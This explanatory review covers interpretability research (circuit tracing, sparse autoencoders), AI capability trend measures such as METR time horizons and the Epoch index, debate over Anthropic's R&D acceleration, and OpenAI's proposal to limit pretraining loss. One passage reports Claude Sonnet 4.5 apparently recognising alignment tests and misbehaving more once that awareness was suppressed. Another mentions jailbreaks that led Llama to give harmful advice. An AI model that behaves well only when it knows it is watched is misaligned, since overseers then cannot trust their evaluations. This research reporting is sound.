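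The clearest success rate comes from poetry. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes activates features for a possible final word before it starts the second line. The researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. This is far above chance, though the scoring may have been generous, because one published success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan ahead or the substitute model doesn't always reproduce the planning.

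Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by comparing one feature's influence on another in the graphs with what happened to the second feature when they removed the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but leaves many errors. The substitute's predictions were fairly accurate one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

Like the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, these interventions put the model in states it never reaches by itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for calling such an explanation faithful. The explanation must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated margin, and the model's training must have covered the altered states. Circuit tracing usually fails the second condition. Some interventions make features negative, which never happens in normal use, and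 making the model give synonyms instead of antonyms took six times the usual activity. An odd answer such as 91 could therefore result from the unnatural intervention rather than a mistake in the graph.

Older methods look for one circuit that performs a whole task, and these circuits can fail on small variations of it. In a standard task, GPT-2 reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits found on one version of the sentence and tested them on others, such as versions with three people or in the passive. A score of 1 conventionally means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole network. Circuits found by one discovery method, containing 5 percent of the network's connections, scored between −0.62 and 0.42 on other versions.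 They did no better on the versions where the method had found them (−0.85 to 0.40), so the problem was the circuits themselves and not only the move to new sentences.

In 2026 researchers began using graphs to predict whether an answer will be good. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer from supplied documents. It reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected graphs than answers that depart from the documents, and it describes a classifier trained to tell the two apart by the shape of the graph. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares graphs with a model's written reasoning to find mismatches like the one in Haiku's account of its addition. These methods could be useful even if nobody understands the individual graphs, but their predictions would then rest on a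 correlation.

None of this shows what a model will do after more training, because a graph describes the current weights and not which features training will strengthen or remove. The account of grokking by Varma and colleagues did predict the effects of further training, because it explained why training favors one circuit over another. Circuit tracing has no equivalent theory of why Haiku adds the way it does.

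### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgment, and they chose the published examples from the successes. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

One reason is that the substitute is inaccurate. Without error nodes, the best substitute for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. For Haiku, the substitute's reconstruction error averaged 21.7 percent. The errors can be much larger on unusual text. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly everything in the graph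 for the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the induction head that located "Sally", a mechanism researchers had already understood in small models. The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. When asked when World War II ended, the model picks option B, and the graph traces this to the B beside 1945 without showing how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

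Naming the features is difficult too. To find a feature that makes Haiku output "during", Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that the model completes with that word. No feature was active on all twelve, which suggests that the substitute had split one idea into many narrow ones. In arithmetic, unlike in most subjects, they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even there, they found that their first labels were often wrong. For example, they had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5.

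*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming and grouping of features. When a prompt tricked Llama 3.1 8B into giving harmful advice, the system found groups of features responsible for the response, and changing those features changed the model's behavior. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have also taken up circuit tracing, publishing replications and extensions with Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

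### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Transcoders are closely related to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have been the main tool for finding features in language models. Both use a large set of features, with few active at a time. An SAE reproduces the model's activity at one point, while a transcoder reproduces what a layer does to that activity. With either method, researchers hope that the features they find are the ones the model really uses.

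Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check SAE results against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features. For real models, researchers have instead asked whether SAEs are useful, because SAEs that find the model's own concepts should help with tasks that depend on those concepts.

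In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, for detecting harmful requests. The probe did better on new kinds of request, including new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The researchers had expected the SAE features to do better there, because they thought the probe would pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. On the new requests, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9 percent of the time. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

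Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. For each dataset, they chose the best classifier from a set of standard methods, then chose again after adding SAE-based classifiers. With plenty of data, an SAE-based classifier was chosen for 14 datasets, but adding these classifiers slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also gave no average improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare.

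SAEs did help Smith's team find a flaw in their data. One feature could separate harmful from harmless requests just by responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before running the comparison, and the fix probably made the linear probe look better. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could uncover such flaws too.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that these tests don't measure what SAEs are supposed to do. Even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe, because the probe learns directly from labeled examples of the concept. Another participant in the discussion added that a model's own concept may differ slightly from the one in the dataset, in which case the model's concept can better predict its behavior. A fairer test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse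 a request.

This is a good objection to treating the results as proof that SAE features are wrong. DeepMind's researchers answered that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, and that they had changed their minds because of many failures, including failed attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Marks thinks SAEs should be most useful when nobody has examples that separate the unwanted behavior from the wanted one. In his demonstration, researchers used them to stop a classifier from relying on gender when guessing people's professions. He accepts that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

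### Useful tools or full understanding

After these results, the DeepMind team gave SAEs lower priority and changed how it judges interpretability in general. Neel Nanda (2025) explained the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda had led the study that found circles in the modular-addition network, and his team had since aimed to reverse-engineer language models in the same way. The team now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress by results on that problem.

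Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic researchers changed a model's behavior without tracing a circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it often recognized that they were tests. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple method. However, it is hard to be sure that subtracting the direction affects only the model's awareness of being tested.

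By this standard, a method can be valuable without explaining much. Orgad, Barez and colleagues likewise argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research should be judged by the decisions it makes possible. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 200 papers on using internal findings to change or improve models. Understanding can also be useful indirectly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. DeepMind's standard also allows for explanation, because the practical problem can be to make a prediction that might fail. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single internal direction, removing that direction should make it comply with harmful requests.

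Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of full understanding. Gao compares practical fixes to changing a program's settings until it works. The program may break again at any time, and someone who doesn't know why the fix worked won't expect it. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that in 2022 the best account of how GPT-2 chooses between "Mary" and "John" needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team at OpenAI has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though it did this by training new models with very few connections rather than by explaining an existing one. Gao acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of whether an explanation accounts for a model's behavior.

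A critic who replied to Gao doubts that full understanding is possible. To be certain of an explanation, researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides the mechanism it describes, which would require understanding the rest of the network too. Self-repair makes this harder. When researchers remove one component, others sometimes compensate, so the removal can have little effect even if the model normally depends on that component.

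## Capability trends over time

Trend plots show how AI models' abilities have grown from one release date to the next. They don't show what happens inside a model, which circuit tracing describes for one model on one prompt. People use trend plots to forecast what AI will be able to do in a few years. In November 2026, a bend in one of these trends started an argument about whether AI is now speeding up its own development.

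### Task length as a measure of ability

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The model itself may take much less time.

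METR finds the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 1/2. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

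For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent success rate on tasks of 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6, which gives the rest of the curve:

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
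| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

Because the curve is so shallow, small changes in success rates change the horizon a lot. If the model had completed 60 percent of 12-hour tasks instead of 50 percent, with the same β, its horizon would have been nearly 24 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for an earlier group of models, so one or two more successes could raise a horizon considerably. Most of those tasks involved cybersecurity and machine learning, which developers train for directly.

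Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### A changing ruler

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR recalculated the horizons with a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes.

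Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend line steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold a year, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore show a slightly different trend.

The new set includes longer tasks. METR needs them because it can't find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half if the model completes nearly every task. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

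METR's next major update came in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

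Measuring a model's time horizon is costly, and it also requires a clear line between success and failure, which a new research direction may lack for years. A model could have a horizon of days on writing programs that a computer can check, but no meaningful horizon on choosing what to program.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks and doesn't need human times. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and chooses them to fit all the known scores as closely as possible:

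score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 50 percent on the easy one and 12 percent on the hard one. The hard benchmark is then 2 units more difficult. A second model that scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and a third that scores 50 percent on the hard one are both 2 units above the first model, so they get the same capability score. Epoch then rescales the units into index points.

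The time horizon uses almost the same formula as the ECI, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. The ECI estimates difficulty only from models' scores, so no outside measure sets the size of a point. A 10-point gain is the same distance anywhere on the scale only because of the formula, and a different formula could turn a straight trend into a curved one.

It is also unclear whether C measures an ability. A measure has construct validity if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines this problem using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Psychologists often look for hidden factors that explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. When researchers apply the same method to language models, the main factor seems to mostly reflect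 model size. The scores rise and fall together, but that could be because larger models do better at nearly everything, without there being one general ability.

Kearns's alternative treats size as a cause of several capabilities, which produce the scores, with some measurement error. This approach removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws did. The thesis is a good reason not to treat a single index as a measurement of general intelligence, though Kearns tested other models of benchmark scores, not the ECI.

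The ECI reflects more than the scale of pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to RL. At least two kinds of training, pretraining and RL, can therefore raise the score, and the score doesn't show which one was responsible.

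### How the forecasts did

The seven-month doubling time was too long. The best models had horizons of about 50 minutes in early 2025, so the trend implied about 2 hours 45 minutes a year later. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 5 hours. The change in METR's tasks explains some of the difference, but probably not a factor of four.

Forecasts that allowed for faster growth were also often too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee explains why a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 already looked implausibly low early that year. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had already completed 14 of them at least once, including four reliably.

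Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, while METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times for Anthropic. Mowshowitz also puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that many readers had considered extreme.

Some forecasters expected growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a sizable share of computing budgets. A 2025 comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argued that RL catching up with pretraining would move the trend forward by less than a year and then stop helping. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, but the forecast extends through 2027.

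People chose to write about these forecasts, often because they were surprised, so the forecasts don't give a fair estimate of how often extrapolation fails. But several of them missed in the same direction, as did the 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and tested each curve on held-out later data. Three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through problems step by step. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ECI and METR's horizon both rely heavily on the kinds of task that developers train models to do.

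The slowdown forecasts have been no more accurate so far, but unlike the seven-month trend, they include a reason for the trend to change. The passage of time doesn't itself improve models, so a trend over time stays straight only while developers keep adding compute and improving data and methods at a steady pace, and while doing so keeps having the same effect.

Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, while RL compute starts at 1 percent of the total and grows fortyfold a year. After two years RL uses the whole budget, so it can then grow only fourfold a year. If ability rises with the logarithm of RL compute, a plot of ability over time will be a straight line for two years and then bend to a shallower slope. The earlier part of the plot gives no reason to expect the bend or to rule it out, but someone who also knows RL's share of the budget can calculate when it will come.

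### Why Anthropic's models began to improve faster

The argument began in November 2026 over an upward bend in the trend. After 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, METR staff concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

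In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI assistance with research caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning.

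The cause of faster progress matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before and plausibly due to AI automating research (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR had also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

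Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculates what its conclusion implies about how much AI multiplies researchers' work. Training compute also contributes to progress, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, AI would have to multiply the work by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the required multiple is now about ten, because easy improvements run out faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models multiply their output about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's guess, but people may not be good at judging how much a tool helps them.

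In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's speedup on the ECI might be the same gain from large-scale RL that OpenAI made about a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the leading models as a group speeding up twice. Nobody credited AI assistance for the 2024 change, because AI agents were not yet good enough at programming. Popst likewise argues that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers.

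This is a serious alternative, because o3 shows that RL can raise the index by itself. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could already reason at length. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic greatly increased its use of RL later that year, and there are no public figures on whether it did.

A sudden jump could account for some of the change too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted the same scores with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement in which Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in that model to human research. If that is right, AI assistance can explain the steeper slope but not the jump. dprkay also notes that one Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's assessment preferred a different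 explanation, which is given only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of the acceleration to computing power for experiments, which is different from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The split depends partly on what we hold fixed, though. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, it might not have bought that computing power without AI.

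### Telling the explanations apart

AI assistance and late RL predict similar index scores up to now, so more scores of the same kind won't help much. They do differ about other evidence:

| Evidence | If AI assistance is the main cause | If late RL is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RL compute by date | No increase large enough to explain the change | A large increase shortly before the change |
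| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Falls faster, if AI also helps with pretraining research | Keeps to its old trend |
| Other companies with similar AI tools | They speed up at about the same time, including OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't speed up a second time |
| Progress over the next few years | Speeds up further as the tools improve | Slows once RL can't take a larger share of compute |
| A random group of researchers loses its AI tools | The group does much less research | The group does only slightly less |

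Pretraining loss is useful because it does not depend on RL (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But a faster fall in loss would not prove that AI was responsible. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes a recent break in OpenAI's loss curve to two years of delayed human work arriving at once. An unchanged trend would not rule out AI assistance either, since the AI might mainly be helping to improve RL.

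*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI data in which researchers' use of AI grew about tenfold after July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly leveled off. This is some evidence against a large effect from AI assistance. However, researchers could have chosen better experiments, or a shortage of computing power could have limited how many they ran.

The most direct test would be to take AI tools away from randomly chosen researchers, because this changes their access to AI while keeping the date the same. If AI makes them about ten times as productive, even a small trial should detect the difference. A trial would slow down a company in a race, but some other evidence already exists. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on pretraining and RL, including the training compute for each, but METR's public report doesn't give separate acceleration figures for the two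 stages.

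## Pretraining loss as a limit on AI development

Pretraining loss was useful evidence in the argument over Anthropic's speedup because it does not depend on RL. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed also using it as a safety rule, with AI developers agreeing on limits to how low their models' loss may go. They would pass each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring what models do. The proposal can work only if loss is a good guide to ability and remains one after developers start trying to stay above a limit.

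### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which are models that have finished pretraining but have not yet gone through RL. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. The main figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports them, are approximate:

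| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model at this level began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki chose loss because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. A program can compress a text by giving probable tokens short codes and improbable ones long codes. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so the average number of bits per token is the loss divided by 0.693. At GPT-3.5's loss, 1,000 tokens from OpenAI's codebase would compress to about 1,430 bits, and at a loss of 0.76, to about 1,100. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress a huge body of text, and that developers' other techniques mostly harness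 this intelligence.

Some laws use training compute as a threshold. Pretraining loss has an advantage over compute because it also falls when developers find better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute would miss.

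*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Loss is hard to compare across companies, it has little connection to the tests that developers act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The last problem makes it hard to judge the size of an improvement. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.6, going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.3, the same step removes only a fifth.

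### The break in early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures by date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and less than six months at the later one. The size of the change depends on how one fits the trend. METR gives a range of about 4 to 10 times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

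OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute, so its lines are not a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods or data.

AI assistance with research is one possible explanation. METR thinks it caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic, but acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence it saw there had several plausible interpretations. At OpenAI, a model released in February or March 2026 depended on research from 2025, but researchers' use of AI grew about tenfold only after July 2026. AI assistance could therefore have helped with the later models, but it is less likely to have started the break.

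gw has a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then released a model in around March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the obstacles gone, OpenAI could also use computing power it had not been able to use before, in several larger training runs one after another. Large runs usually take three or four months, so gw thinks there was enough time for this between March and the training of GPT-6.2 Astra. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but considers it the explanation to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

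The figures fit this account fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If a model reached 0.76 in about September 2026, loss had fallen by 0.15 in the three and a half years since GPT-4's release, or about 0.04 a year. This is twice the rate before the break and about a quarter of the rate after it. If delayed work caused the break, the fall should slow to about 0.04 a year once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI assistance caused it, the fall should stay fast or get faster until loss nears its floor. The next few models should help distinguish the two explanations.

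Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests the difference is partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. A slower earlier decline makes any later speedup look larger as a ratio. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain a speedup at Anthropic, so if Anthropic's speedup is real, it must have another cause.

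The break could also be partly an artifact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI admits that its set of held-out code is small. Newer models may have trained on more code, which would improve their scores on code more than their predictions in general. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text equally well. Without a correction, the measured loss would then understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the trend before 2026 look too flat. This would not create a bend in 2026, because the change came in 2024.

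Loss is generally hard to compare across models trained on different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the methods and the public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on benchmarks because they considered comparing loss on one fixed dataset invalid. Over those years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changes in training data, which make losses hard to compare, were therefore the biggest source of progress in their experiment.

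### Why capability scores didn't bend too

If loss measures something close to intelligence, scores on capability indices should also have begun to rise faster in early 2026. In a research note on December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich examined two of these indices, the ECI and METR's own MCI, and found no change in trend at that time. Their hypothesis, as Techkoll describes it, is that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use output tokens, including the reasoning they write before they answer. Benchmarks usually let models write a lot, so under this hypothesis a model that reasons well at length can score higher with no change in its loss.

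Suppose an index rises 15 points a year. In 2025, 2 of those points come from lower loss and 13 from better use of output tokens. In 2026, the split is 10 and 5. The contribution from loss has grown fivefold, but the index still rises in a straight line.

The weakness of this explanation is that it requires progress on one factor to slow at about the time progress on the other speeds up. This could happen if OpenAI moved people and computing power from RL to pretraining, but there is no public evidence that it did. Researchers could test the explanation by limiting all the models to the same small number of output tokens. If the explanation is right, the scores should then follow loss more closely and bend in early 2026.

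The opposite mismatch occurred in 2024, when OpenAI's scores improved faster, as nostalgebraist pointed out, while its loss stayed almost flat. Pachocki acknowledges in his post that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, which accounts for this mismatch.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied to Pachocki on December 4. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, summarizes three drawbacks he sees to using loss as a limit: it doesn't measure what models gain from RL, developers can shift it by changing how they train a model or format the test, and a limit would push developers toward RL, which could be more dangerous.

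For the first drawback, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a capability index. oaoage gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's index as 166. If the two versions of the index are on roughly the same scale, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra.

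So a limit of 0.90 in 2024 would have allowed o3 but not GPT-4.5, the less capable model. But loss may still rank models fairly well when their later training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long stretch of reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. It is also unclear how much RL could have achieved with a worse base model. If GPT-3.5's base model scored far below 149 after the same RL as o3, that would support Pachocki's view that RL harnesses what pretraining provides.

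Four OpenAI models can't show how much progress a limit would leave untouched. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, adjusted it for differences in how the models divide text into tokens, and fitted the formula

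score = a − b·L + 6.9·t

where L is the loss and t is the release date in years. If two models have the same loss and one came out a year later, the formula predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that rate remains at fixed loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code. This is some evidence against the worry that OpenAI's curve reflects a growing emphasis on code, although it comes from other companies' models.

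Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also applies to the leading closed models. Scores would then rise by about 14 points over two years instead of 27. The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, but the release date is again only a stand-in, here for better RL, longer reasoning and anything else that improved over those 18 months. The two rates also come from somewhat different groups, one from all 19 models and the other from the record-setters.

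### From loss to danger

To choose a limit, developers would need to know something about what models past it could do. The evidence so far mostly helps rank models. Given similar later training, a model with lower loss will probably be more capable overall, but that doesn't mean anyone can predict which ability will appear at which loss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

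The figure of 0.76 for mathematics doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because OpenAI identified it after seeing the results. Pachocki did make his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but he didn't specify what the transformative abilities will be, so almost any impressive result in that range could count as a success. The forecast would be more useful if he had named an ability, a test and a score, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding.

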